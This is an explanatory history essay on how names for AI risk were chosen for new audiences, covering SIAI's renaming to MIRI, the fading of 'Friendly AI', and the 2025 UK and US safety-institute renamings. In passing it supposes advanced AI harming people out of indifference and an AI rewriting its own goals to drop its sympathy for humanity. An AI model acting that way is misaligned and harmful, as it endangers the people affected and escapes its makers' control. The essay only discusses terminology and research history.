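# How names for AI risk were chosen for new audiences, and what this does to the field's history

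## What counts as renaming a risk for a new audience?

Since the middle of the twentieth century, some scientists and philosophers have worried that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves and then fail to control them. Moore and Gottlieb, in *Alignment*, quote Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, as expecting "the machines to take control" at some stage. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell wrote in 2016, in a passage that Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* reproduces, that running an optimising process more intelligent than the humans who wrote its objectives is dangerous because its behaviour is hard to predict and its effects may be impossible to undo.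 At the extreme this is an existential risk, which AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* defines, after the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as the risk of an outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The fear that criminals or armies will misuse AI is separate. British ministers made this distinction in a written statement to Parliament of 24 February 2025, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reprints, saying that risks might come from malicious users and also "from the models themselves".

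Most of the names for this worry come from a few groups. In July 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), whose stated purpose was to create a "Friendly", self-improving AI. The "singularity" in its name meant runaway growth of machine intelligence, though many people knew the word from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who used it for accelerating technological change in general. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford, followed in 2005, and his book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Machine-learning laboratories came next, including OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Governments became much more involved in 2023, when Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute.

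These groups addressed very different people. Timelines Wiki describes 2000 to 2012 as closely tied to transhumanism, the movement to enhance humans through technology, and the following decade as a time of separation from it. A name that pleased futurists in 2005 could embarrass a professor in 2015. A name's reputation can also reverse within a few years. David Krueger, an AI researcher who helped set up the British institute, reports in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that a colleague recently told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the colleague might have said the opposite five years earlier.

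### Renaming, coinage, drift and takeover

A strategic renaming is a deliberate change of name that somebody makes in order to affect how a chosen audience receives a group, a problem or a field. It is easy to see one where there was none, since words change for other reasons too. Four cases need separating:

- A deliberate renaming puts a new name in place of an old one. SIAI became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013.
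- A coinage gives a name to an idea that had none. Bostrom wrote of "perverse instantiation" when an AI achieves its goal destructively, as by paralysing people's faces into smiles after its makers asked it to make them smile.
- Drift is a change of meaning that comes from use and that nobody decided on. "Alignment" came to mean, for many engineers, getting chatbots to do what their users want.
- In a takeover another group acquires the word. The word "Singularity" passed to Singularity University, a Californian educational organisation, when it bought SIAI's annual conference in December 2012.

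The first and last examples come from the same episode, so the categories apply to what happened to each word rather than to whole events.

A new name is a renaming if an older name already referred to the same thing, and a coinage if none did. Bostrom's vocabulary includes both clear coinages and doubtful cases. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when someone hires another person to act for them and cannot be sure that the person will. AI Impacts lists a "second principal-agent problem", between a developer and the AI they have built, which is a coinage because it names a new case. "Control problem" is harder to classify. Bostrom uses it for the problem of how the makers of a superintelligence could control what it does, whereas Yudkowsky's older term, "Friendly AI", refers to a kind of machine, one whose effects are good for humanity. Whether the change counts as a renaming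 depends on whether one thinks the two terms describe the same subject or that control and benevolence are different aims.

Drift and takeover are harder still to tell apart, because people who lose a word tend to feel that somebody took it. Some of those who worry about extinction have complained that AI companies took "alignment" from them and applied it to making products behave. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, rejects the complaint in a comment on *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone*. He says that no community ever used the word purely and clearly enough for another to corrupt it, and he blames a community that was bad at defining its terms. Krueger's *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* also fits drift better than takeover, because a takeover requires an identifiable group and an act by which it acquired the word, and Krueger describes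 neither. In Krueger's account, GPT-3, the 2020 language model from which ChatGPT descends, could do many tasks but did not reliably follow instructions. Researchers who had dismissed talk of an AI "wanting" things now had a practical problem much like the one such talk described, and they used the word that was already available.

Drift matters to a history of renaming because it can prompt the next deliberate change. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* prefers "alignment" to "safety" as a description of its writer's concern, but adds that "alignment" is slipping on "the semantic treadmill" and that he may soon need another word. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that is skilled at roughly the range of tasks people can do.) Krueger likewise remembers that people popularised "AI existential safety" to fight the dilution of "AI safety", although that dilution had seemed useful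 a few years before.

### A test for strategic renaming

A renaming counts as strategic if a person or body decided on it with an audience in mind and their reason is on record. When SIAI changed its name, a reader commenting on *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence Research Institute* welcomed the change because "Singularity" had largely lost its meaning and gave newcomers odd first impressions. The comment dates from the time and mentions both an audience and a reason, but the reader had not made the decision, so it is evidence of how one supporter received the name, not of why the institute chose it.

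The American government's renaming of its AI safety institute in 2025 easily meets the test. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) attributes the decision to Lutnick, who announced on 3 June that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The audience was industry, since the parent agency, NIST (2025), described the centre as "industry’s primary point of contact" within the government. Lutnick also gave a reason. In MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, he complains of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promises that such standards will no longer limit innovators.

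Britain's change of the same year, from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute, counts as a renaming for a new audience, though the evidence for the audience is weaker than for the other conditions. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the change. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) explained that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks. The audience has to be inferred from his choice to announce the name at the Munich Security Conference.

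The word "FOOM", a comic-book noise for an AI's sudden leap in ability, does not meet the first condition, because its author is unknown and so there is no decision to examine. Commenters on *Anti-FOOM (stop trying to make your cute pet name the thing)* could trace it as far back as a blog post by the economist Robin Hanson from 19 November 2008, and one was unsure whether Yudkowsky had coined it.

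A name that fails this test may still have been chosen strategically, because people can choose a name carefully in a private conversation and write nothing down. In that case, strategy is unproven. Passing the test shows intention, but not whether the audience responded as hoped or whether the thing named stayed the same.

### How good is the evidence?

The best evidence that a name was chosen for a new audience is a reason given at the time by the people who chose it. MIRI (2013) gives an unusually full explanation. Its staff reported market research in which researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". A record of the deliberation before a choice can be even better evidence, because it includes the rejected names. *Some alternatives to "Friendly AI"* tries out terms on an imagined sceptic, who replies that a general AI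 guaranteed to be safe is impossible and the research programme is a pipe dream. The piece admits that its answer to the sceptic is probably not very reassuring, then considers "high-assurance AGI", a phrase borrowed from an established branch of computer science.

The next best evidence is a comparison of dated versions of a mission statement, web page or paper. For example, according to Timelines Wiki, SIAI's tax filings from 2000 to 2006 gave its purpose as creating a Friendly, self-improving AI, and the stated purpose changed in 2007. Such a comparison shows what changed and roughly when, without relying on anyone's memory or candour. It ranks below a stated reason only because it doesn't show the motive. It is usually better evidence than a stated reason of whether the new name refers to the same risk as the old one.

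Later recollections are weaker evidence, though their quality varies. Christiano recalls that he switched from "AI control" to "AI alignment" in 2017, at the suggestion of MIRI and Rob Bensinger, who worked there. He also says that his web address changed from ai-control.com to ai-alignment.com, which anyone can check against archived pages. Krueger recalls that "AI safety" came in around 2015 as an effort to make worry about extinction respectable. His recollection is weaker than Christiano's because it attributes a purpose to other people, and he marks it as his own view.

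The weakest evidence is inference from timing or from a change of wording alone. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, argues that the American change was deliberate and marked a turn from long-term risk towards speed and competitiveness. He may well be right, but the main evidence for this is Lutnick's statement. Without such a statement, timing is consistent with nearly any explanation. Washington dropped "safety" less than four months after London did, but the dates alone cannot show that one government copied the other.

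Even the top grade needs care, because an announcement is part of the renaming it explains. Its writers want to win a new audience and keep their existing supporters, so they have a motive to insist that nothing important has changed. MIRI assured its donors in 2013 that its mission "remains the same", in a post that also described shifting priorities and a "transition in our activities". TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* reports that Kyle said in 2025 that the British institute's work "won’t change". Yet eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* reports that his department's press release ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech, and the institute gained a team on criminal misuse. The department itself called the change a "reset" (DSIT, 2025). Announcements can also exaggerate the change. The Commerce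 Department spoke of "transforming" its institute, while NIST noted that the institute would keep operating inside NIST as before.

People looking back have less to promote, and they are often franker about motive. Krueger says, roughly, that "AI safety" was picked as a broad name to borrow respectability, and it is hard to imagine an organisation announcing that. But people looking back get the earlier meanings of words wrong, since they usually have a stake in what the words should mean now. Krueger writes that people began using "AI alignment" for the problem of stopping a superintelligent system from going rogue and killing everyone. Christiano says that alignment never meant that. Both men were there and are describing the same few years, so only documents from that time can settle it. Christiano cites an early MIRI paper that defined an "aligned" system as one that "reliably pursues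 beneficial goals". That is broader than not killing everyone, which favours his version, though a definition in one paper does not show how people talked.

### Actors' and analysts' categories

Historians and sociologists distinguish actors' categories, the terms or groupings that the people under study used themselves at the time, from analysts' categories, which later scholars apply to them. In *Actor’s and Analysts’ Categories in the Social Analysis of Science*, the sociologist Collins gives the example of a visitor who tries to explain life in an Amazonian tribe in terms of mortgages. The visitor would find no pattern, because the tribe does not organise its life around mortgages.

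Histories of AI risk often apply a label to things that predate it. Timelines Wiki starts its timeline of "AI safety" with a seventeenth-century legend about a golem, a man of clay that obeys orders too literally. The compilers supplied that label, since nobody who told the story was doing AI safety. This is fine as long as readers can see that the label was added later. A history of MIRI on the Longterm Wiki does this well. It says that the institute turned to "alignment" in its early years, then immediately adds that the term came over a decade later.

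"Strategic renaming" is an analysts' category, but it grows out of a word the actors used. MIRI's staff wrote of a "transition in branding", and Krueger speaks of "rebranding". The category therefore meets Collins's requirement that analysts build their categories on those of the actors. Collins also accepts that analysts must sometimes contradict the actors and say, in effect, that they misunderstand their own world, but he worries about analysts who do so only when it suits their side. Applied to names, this means asking the same questions about a government that drops "safety" as about a charity that drops "Singularity", whatever one thinks of either.

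On 10 May 2023, *AI Notkilleveryoneism* (Worley, 2023) used that joking name for the aim of building AI that does not kill everyone. This shows that the word was in circulation by then, but not who coined it. In the table below, an audience is "stated" if the people responsible for the name identified it at the time, and "inferred" if it is based on the setting or on later accounts.

| Old name | New name | Year | Intended audience |
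|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 2013 | Researchers (stated) |
| Friendly AI | Control problem | 2014 | Readers of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (inferred) |
| Existential risk from AI, as a research subject | AI safety | 2015–2016 | Machine-learning researchers (inferred) |
| Control problem, AI control | AI alignment | 2017, in Christiano's usage | Researchers on the problem (inferred) |
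| AI safety | AI existential safety | About 2020 | Researchers who took "safety" broadly (inferred) |
| AI safety | AI notkilleveryoneism | By May 2023 | People already following the debate (inferred) |
| UK AI Safety Institute | UK AI Security Institute | February 2025 | National-security officials (inferred) |
| U.S. AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | June 2025 | The AI industry (stated) |

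## Why did the Singularity Institute become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute?

The founders of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence meant its name literally. They planned to bring about a singularity by building an AI. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a Foresight Institute notice from about April 2001, Yudkowsky wrote that the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose was "to directly implement the Singularity". It would design and teach a "seed AI", a program able to understand and rewrite itself, which would become the first AI to surpass human beings.

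The founders knew that such a machine might do harm. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) asked whether it would benefit the world and described the design features that would make it benevolent. But his remedy was a better design, which the institute would build itself and recommend to other AI projects.

### From building AI to reducing its risks

Ten years later the institute had changed its aim but not its name. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* and the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) contain its successive statements of purpose. The *Timeline* takes several of them from tax filings.

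| When | Stated purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" | Timelines Wiki |
| 2007 | "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" | Timelines Wiki |
| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, foster a research community for it, and otherwise improve humanity's chances of surviving new technology | Timelines Wiki |
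| August 2011 | "To ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society" | Singularity Institute |
| 2013 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, through research, publicity and advice and, "as necessary", by building one with humane, stable goals | Timelines Wiki |

Outsiders had noticed the new aim by 2010. That June, *Singularity Summit* (2010), a post by the charity evaluator GiveWell, described the institute's mission as reducing the risks of creating AI that far exceeds human abilities. The writer knew the institute only from two blogs and from talking to its president, Michael Vassar, so its own people were probably describing the mission this way.

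The name changed gradually. According to Timelines Wiki, the institute helped found an AI project called OpenCog in 2008, and its director of research, Ben Goertzel, ran it. By 2012 people usually called the institute the "Singularity Institute". When someone online asked why "AI" had dropped out of the name, one reader joked that the institute "was for AI before it was against it", and another concluded that the problem was the word "for" in "Institute for Artificial Intelligence".

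By the end of 2012, the staff had also changed their account of their own past. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), they claimed to have argued "since our founding in 2000" that self-improving AI was an existential risk. That is hard to reconcile with the 2001 notice, or with a tax filing that gave creating such an AI as the institute's whole purpose. Timelines Wiki dates Yudkowsky's realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality to between 2000 and 2003. The claim is fair for the later years of the decade, but it attributes the staff's 2012 views to the founders in 2000.

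### Two meanings of "singularity"

The popular meaning of "singularity" was changing along with the institute's aim. The institute used the word for the intelligence explosion I. J. Good had described in 1965, in which machines that can design better machines improve themselves very quickly. Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's executive director in November 2011, still treated the two terms as synonyms in a 2012 paper (Muehlhauser and Salamon 2012). But the success of Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* made his sense of the word, accelerating change, the usual one.

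Kurzweil's forecast and the intelligence explosion are separate claims. Kurzweil extrapolated from curves of technological progress, so a critic could attack his forecast by showing that the curves flatten. An intelligence explosion needs only one AI good enough at improving AI, so even a complete refutation of Kurzweil would not address the institute's main worry.

The institute had done much to create the confusion. It ran an annual conference called the Singularity Summit from 2006, and its 2011 plan put Kurzweil first in a list of prestigious speakers. The same plan proposed publishing articles on KurzweilAI.net. Anyone who learned of the institute through these channels had good reason to think it was part of Kurzweil's movement.

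### The LessWrong thread of June 2012

On 19 June 2012 somebody at the institute asked readers of LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky had founded, to help find a new name. The date comes from an automatic link back on an earlier thread, *Help! Name suggestions needed for Rationality-Inst!*, which sought a name for the spin-off that became the Center for Applied Rationality. The new post, *Suggest alternate names for the “Singularity Institute”*, begins with a potential supporter who had found the institute's old website and sent its short summary to an AI researcher to learn whether to take it seriously. The researcher saw the word "Singularity" and replied with a critique of Kurzweil's curves, apparently without reading the summary, which did not mention accelerating change. The writer added that a friend in Britain avoided the word when discussing AI risk because people he knew thought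 Kurzweil's version "a bit mental".

The post offered four names that its writer had not spent much effort on: The Center for AI Safety, A.I. Impacts Research, Beneficial Architectures Research and The I.J. Good Institute. Readers liked The Center for AI Safety best, and one thought it described the institute's work most accurately. Several found the I.J. Good Institute prestigious, but others did not know who Good was. "Beneficial Architectures" made people think of better buildings or earthquake safety. Readers also suggested dozens of other names, including the AI Risk Reduction Center, the Institute for Machine Ethics and, less seriously, the Center for Slightly Less Probable Extinction.

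Some readers doubted that the institute needed a new name. One asked for "rigorous evidence" and complained that the institute was considering an expensive and risky move on the basis of "mere anecdote". He suggested that the researcher in the anecdote might have skimmed the summary and honestly misunderstood it, because its opening described AI that would "snowball" through a cascade of self-improvements, which can sound much like accelerating change. If so, a tagline such as "Pioneering safe-AI research" and a clearer summary would solve the problem cheaply.

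He was right that the evidence was thin. Another reader reported that a prestigious academic had dismissed the institute because of its name, but that brought the total to only two anecdotes. Such anecdotes may undercount the problem, as someone else pointed out, because the institute never hears from people who get a dismissive answer and lose interest. A fair test would have been to send the same summary to similar researchers under two names and compare the replies. The post did at least propose "market testing" before any decision.

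Other readers worried about losing existing supporters. One argued that people interested in accelerating change would naturally come across the institute, and that some of them were clever and comfortable with strange ideas. He asked whether "Louie", presumably Louie Helm, later its deputy director, had not found it that way. He suggested leaving the old name to an organisation that ran the Summit and moving most of the staff to a new one for AI risk. The obstacle was that the Summit brought in much of the institute's revenue.

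Some readers also criticized the most popular candidate. One found "safety" "a bit juvenile", though he didn't know why. The word reminded another of parents telling their children to fasten their seatbelts. A third asked who would want to associate with people worried about the safety of something that did not exist yet. Several readers also objected to "Friendly" because they expected newcomers to find it unsophisticated.

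The harshest critic, who posted as private_messaging, argued that an honest organisation first redefines its goals and makes a plan, and only then finds a name to summarise them. He said the institute was doing the reverse by studying how people had reacted to one name and looking for another that would attract more donations. He thought "Center for AI Safety" would be close to a lie, because nobody at the institute worked on the safety of self-driving cars or planned to. He also thought an off-putting name was useful to the public, since it helped people recognise cranks. Other readers called him a troll and asked the moderators to step in, though one wrote that his comments made sense "despite the source and tone".

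Part of his argument is factually wrong. The institute's goals had already changed, and the old name described its goals in 2000 better than those in 2012, so a new name could be more accurate. His stronger point is that a broad word like "safety" could win goodwill for a narrow project.

### The agreement with Singularity University

The post said "We almost certainly won't change our name within the next year", but less than six months later the institute had committed itself to doing so. On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012), whose co-founder and chancellor was Kurzweil, announced that it had acquired the Singularity Summit and would also acquire the "Singularity Institute" brand and the web address singularity.org. The institute would carry on "under a new brand to be determined".

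MIRI put this more gently in January, when its staff wrote that they had "agreed to change the name" to avoid confusion between the two organisations, although selling the brand had left them little choice. People did confuse the two. In the June thread, a reader reported that people around the university called it simply "Singularity", as in "I was at Singularity". Even the press release was inconsistent about who had started the conference, crediting the institute in one paragraph and Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel in another.

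The agreement explains why the institute had to change its name that winter, but it had wanted to do so before then. In the June thread, people inside the institute already thought that "Singularity" kept away the people they most wanted to reach. Neither side recorded whether the university asked for the name or the institute offered it. Quite possibly, the institute was glad to sell a name it had begun to find embarrassing. In the end, the old name went to the organisation that ran the Summit and the staff continued under a new one, much as the reader in June had suggested. According to the Singularity Institute, most of the proceeds went into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team".

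### How the institute picked its new name

Any name without "Singularity" would have ended the confusion with the university, so that problem doesn't explain why the institute chose this one. The staff explained the choice on 30 January 2013, saying it came "after much discussion and market research". The researchers consulted disliked "partisan" names and also advised using a very general name, because an organisation's activities can change. The staff expected supporters to complain that "MIRI" does not express what the institute does, and called this "a feature, not a bug".

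The staff listed the Center for Intelligent Systems at Berkeley, the AI laboratories at Stanford and MIT, the Santa Fe Institute and the Institute for Advanced Study (IAS) as models. A reader of the June thread had similarly argued that names about safety or friendliness would remind people of Hollywood, so the institute should choose one that implied advanced technical research and some prestige, "think IAS". He proposed the Center for Advanced AI Research. There is no evidence that the staff took the idea from him, but "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" fits his description better than any of the four names in the original post.

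The market research is the weakest part of the explanation. MIRI seems never to have published it, and Muehlhauser added no figures when he repeated the finding in MIRI's *March Newsletter*. So it is unclear how many researchers the institute asked, which names it showed them, and whether they were strangers or sympathisers. This last point matters because sympathisers' answers could not show how a sceptical professor would react to the name. The testing must also have been quick unless it began soon after the June thread, since the institute had no new name on 6 December and by 30 January its staff had been getting used to "MIRI" for "the past few weeks".

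The comparison with famous institutes is also inconclusive. The Institute for Advanced Study can use an uninformative name because everyone in its world already knows what it is, which was not true of a small charity in Berkeley. A stranger who read "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" might easily think its staff were trying to build machine intelligence. A reader had warned in June that "Center for Advanced AI Research" could frighten people worried about AI by giving the same impression. But the new name did avoid private_messaging's objection to "safety", since it did not suggest anything about self-driving cars.

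The choice of "MIRI" was a strategic renaming, since it had a stated decision, audience and reason. Giving up "Singularity" was partly strategic and partly a condition of the brand's sale to the university. Later summaries tend to miss this distinction. Timelines Wiki, for instance, says the new name better reflects the institute's focus on AI research and does not connect the change with the sale. Its overview also dates the change to 2012, although its detailed timeline gives the correct date.

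### Did the mission remain the same?

The staff said that the mission "remains the same" and quoted it, and the quotation matches the August 2011 plan word for word. This is good evidence that the mission was not new in January, because Muehlhauser had spent over a hundred hours preparing that plan with his colleagues and the board had ratified it, as he recalled in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*.

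Yet the sentence is so broad that it would still have applied after almost any change. An institute could make sure that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society by building it, by persuading others to be careful, or by proving theorems. The mission had changed a great deal since 2000, when the purpose was to create an AI. The 2013 statement kept that idea only as a last resort, for use "as necessary".

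The institute's work changed at the time of the renaming. In the December newsletter Muehlhauser wrote that for twelve years the institute had "largely focused on movement-building", through the Summit, LessWrong and other programmes. He thought it now had enough supporters to "Pivot to Research", and said it would spend a much larger share of its money on research in 2013. The university had taken over the Summit, and the new Center for Applied Rationality had taken over the rationality training. The Singularity Institute had prepared for some of this in 2011, when it made open problems in Friendly AI theory its first strategy and hoped to pass its rationality training to another group. But it had also planned to expand the Summit, so the changes only partly followed the 2011 plan.

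Muehlhauser announced the pivot in December, before the institute had made its new name public, which is a partial answer to the complaint that it was changing its name before its goals. The new website opened in February with the institute's research and research advisers on the home page, and MIRI explained that the design reflected the shift from movement-building to technical research. The name, the website and the work all changed within about three months, all to make the institute look more like a place for researchers.

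The institute also applied its new name to work it had done under the old one. In November 2012 Yudkowsky, Christiano and two mathematicians, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Barasz, met in Berkeley for what the December newsletter called "A Week of Friendly AI Math at the Singularity Institute". By March the institute was calling the meeting "the 1st MIRI Workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection". The participants had worked on how a formal system can reason about its own reliability, which the later title describes in terms a logician would recognise. That title left out "Friendly AI" as well as "Singularity". The title pages of reissued papers are also an unreliable guide to when the name changed. The current edition of *Creating Friendly AI*, from 2001, prints "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" under Yudkowsky's name, although the institute took that name more than a decade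 after the paper first appeared.

### Did researchers respond to the new name?

There is very little evidence that the new name led researchers to join the institute or take it more seriously. No researcher seems to have said so publicly. MIRI scheduled a second workshop for April 2013 and tentatively planned more for the summer and autumn, but the workshop series had begun under the old name. The winter fundraiser met its goal and raised $230,000, but it closed on 20 January, ten days before the name change was announced.

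Some researchers were willing to deal with the institute while it was still called the Singularity Institute. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig mentioned Yudkowsky and Friendly AI in the 2009 edition of their standard textbook on AI. On 14 December 2012 IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, invited its staff to a talk by visitors it introduced as being from the Singularity Institute. That month Bill Hibbard, an emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, became a research associate of the institute. He had recently won its $1,000 prize for a paper on unintended AI behaviour. The name therefore didn't keep every researcher away, though it may have deterred others, and nobody can count how many.

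Many of the institute's difficulties had causes other than its name. In a February 2011 conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2011), a sceptic from GiveWell accepted that unfriendly AI was an existential risk but doubted that the institute's work would help. He said that the people who ought to know best mostly ignored its arguments or disagreed with them. Impressive people spoke at the Summit, but few of them endorsed the institute's mission or its ability to carry it out. A new name would not persuade scientists who had understood the institute's arguments and rejected them.

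The institute's standing improved in the following years. Timelines Wiki records that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell, gave it $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017. By then the institute had run workshops for years, published technical papers, changed its approach to publicity and appointed a new director, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had brought the subject to a much wider public. The new name may have helped, but any effect it had is hard to separate from the effects of these other developments.

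## Why did "Friendly AI" fall out of use?

The Singularity Institute kept the term "Friendly AI" when it renamed itself MIRI. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) still used the term when it appeared in the philosophy journal *Think* in March 2014. Three months later Muehlhauser was publicly looking for a replacement, and by late November MIRI had begun to write about "aligned" AI instead.

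### What the capital F meant

Yudkowsky capitalized "Friendly" to mark it as a technical term. A Friendly AI is a machine powerful enough to reshape the world whose actions turn out well because it promotes humane values. It does not have to be warm, or even conscious. An Unfriendly AI could be charming and dislike no one, yet still kill people as a side effect of doing something else.

"Friendly AI" was also shorthand for the theory of how to build such a machine. One part of the theory was the technical problem of getting an AI to do what its makers intend. The other part, which MIRI called "Friendliness content", was the question of which goals the AI ought to have. *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* later separated the two and said that almost all technical work on "alignment" had been on the first. But a newcomer who hears "friendly" is more likely to think of the second,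 and to imagine researchers debating what a nice machine would want.

Insiders did not agree on a definition either. In *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"*, a LessWrong reader compared several. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom had defined Friendly AI as "AI systems designed to be of low risk", while Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon had defined it as "an AI with a stable, desirable utility function". A utility function scores outcomes by how much the AI prefers them, and an AI without one could meet the first definition but not the second. Another reader pointed out that Muehlhauser and Salamon treated "Oracle AI", which only answers questions, as an alternative to Friendly AI, although an oracle could also meet their definition.

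### What outsiders heard

The capital F that marked "Friendly" as a technical term can't be heard in speech, and many readers overlooked it. In *Some alternatives to "Friendly AI"*, Muehlhauser worried that the term might suggest that MIRI was trying to build C-3PO, the robot from *Star Wars*. One commenter thought it had come to sound like a companion robot, a product that hardly existed when Yudkowsky invented the term. Another said people took it to mean "an AI that is your friend, or an AI that obeys orders". A reader elsewhere was reminded of user-friendly software, where the friendliness is only on the surface.

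Taking "friendly" to mean obedient was a worse misreading than taking it to mean companionable. A reader who imagines a companion robot will think the research frivolous, but one who imagines an obedient machine has misunderstood the aim of the research, because an obedient machine will also carry out harmful orders.

A mailing-list exchange from January 2014 shows how badly a thoughtful outsider could misunderstand "friendliness". A subscriber forwarded MIRI's announcement of a conversation about its strategy and wondered whether anyone could prove that there is no way to ensure "friendliness". Bruno (2014) agreed that nobody could guarantee it, but thought people could make unfriendliness much less likely by being "polite and respectful" to the machines. Bruno expected built-in friendly instincts, such as the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov had suggested, to work only until the machines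 came to resent them. Politeness may help with a machine that takes offence, but Yudkowsky feared one that would harm people out of indifference, which politeness would not prevent.

Some critics understood more and still objected. *Robot Ethics*, a university web page, recognized that the Singularity Institute did not expect an AI to share human values by default, but objected that an AI able to change its own programming might pursue some of its goals by changing others, including its sympathy for humanity. One of Yudkowsky's supporters answered this kind of worry by saying that a friend who tries to turn himself into someone who wants to hurt you is not your friend. Another reader complained that this answer slid from "friendly", meaning kindly, to "friend", which implies a much closer bond. If supporters argued from the everyday meaning of the word, they could not fairly blame outsiders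 for reading it that way.

### Muehlhauser's five candidates

People had been dissatisfied with the term for several years by the time Muehlhauser wrote his post. A commenter found a 2009 thread on the institute's mailing list in which Salamon, Tim Freeman and Vincent Fagot discussed other names, including "safely scalable AI", "humane AI", "benevolent AI" and "moral AI". None of these replaced "Friendly AI".

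Muehlhauser published his own list on 15 June 2014. He mentioned AI researchers when discussing the first two candidates in the table below. For the others, the audience is mostly inferred from the reaction he described.

| Candidate | Audience in view | What he liked | Reaction he feared |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI safety, or safe AGI | AI researchers, governments, the public | Easy to interpret, and people like being safe | Making such a system safe is impossible |
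| High-assurance AGI | AI researchers | A close analogy with safety-critical software | Even harder to believe than "safe AGI" |
| AGI control, or superintelligence control | People in general | Suggests containment, which sounds feasible | Confining sentient robots repeats the wrongs of slavery |
| Ethical AGI | Intelligent people who distrust philosophy | Nothing | The work is philosophy, assumes that moral facts exist, and consists mostly of choosing goals |
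| Beneficial AGI | People who respect mathematics and engineering | Better than "ethical" | Cranks are writing about niceness without any maths |

"High-assurance" was the most accurate of these as a description of MIRI's plans, though Muehlhauser thought "high-assurance AGI" sounded a bit like "Totally safe all-powerful demon lord". Engineers use "high-assurance" for systems such as autopilots and Mars rover software, which they build from the start to give unusually strong guarantees because a failure could kill people or lose billions of dollars. But the comparison also drew attention to how far away such guarantees were for AI. *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering*, which uses both "AGI safety" and "high-assurance AGI", includes a warning from a 2010 US Air Force report that engineers could already build highly autonomous systems but lacked the verification methods to certify any except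 the less autonomous ones.

He was willing to consider a name that would give newcomers a wrong impression, as long as it kept them listening. He argued that "AGI control" would be believable because it would make people think of containment. He did not think containment was likely to be the final solution, but he wrote that it was "okay if they learn later" that it wasn't.

Muehlhauser imagined almost all the reactions in the post. The main exception concerns "safety". A friend had warned him that AI researchers would take offence and ask whether he thought their own work was unsafe. He replied that he had never heard anyone say this, and that researchers already discussed "safe reinforcement learning" (reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it) without annoying their colleagues. This was an informal observation about the audience he cared about. He ended undecided, calling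 "AGI safety" his "least-disliked term" and wishing he knew of something better.

### A dispute about audiences

The commenters disagreed about the names largely because they had different audiences in mind. One of them called "Friendly AI" "something of an albatross around our necks" because he talked with parts of the British government about the risks of AGI and could never use the term there without seriously undermining his own points. Muehlhauser's later reply calls him Toby, and he was very probably Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute. Ord followed British AI policy, and when the government published its National AI Strategy in 2021, he and Ó hÉigeartaigh issued a joint statement welcoming its commitments on "AI safety research", a phrase that officials could use without embarrassment.

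His comment is some of the best evidence in the thread because he regularly spoke to the audience he was describing. But he was explaining why he avoided the term, and did not report that an official had laughed at it. He also recalled that nobody had originally chosen "Friendly AI" to win over policymakers or academics. According to a summary of his 2001 text, *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky did expect a research project to be more likely to take Friendly AI into account if academics knew and approved of it. So he wanted their approval, though he may not have chosen the name to get it.

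The longest objection to "safe AI" almost certainly came from Yudkowsky, since Muehlhauser replied to its writer as the person who had probably picked "Friendly AI". The first of his two complaints was that the phrase misdescribed the research. He thought "safe AI" suggested that AIs are dangerous for some mysterious reason and that engineers can fix this by adding a "conscience module" to an otherwise sound machine. He believed that nearly all self-improving AIs would be indifferent to human survival, and that the remedy was to build one from the ground up with goals very close to an idealised version of humanity's own.

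He had made a similar point the previous autumn, in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*. He had never had much hope of going to an AGI project thirty years later, just before it destroyed the world, and giving it results that would make its AI safe. The project's staff would need to have worked with great concern from the beginning. A name that suggested a late repair would therefore encourage a plan he thought unlikely to work.

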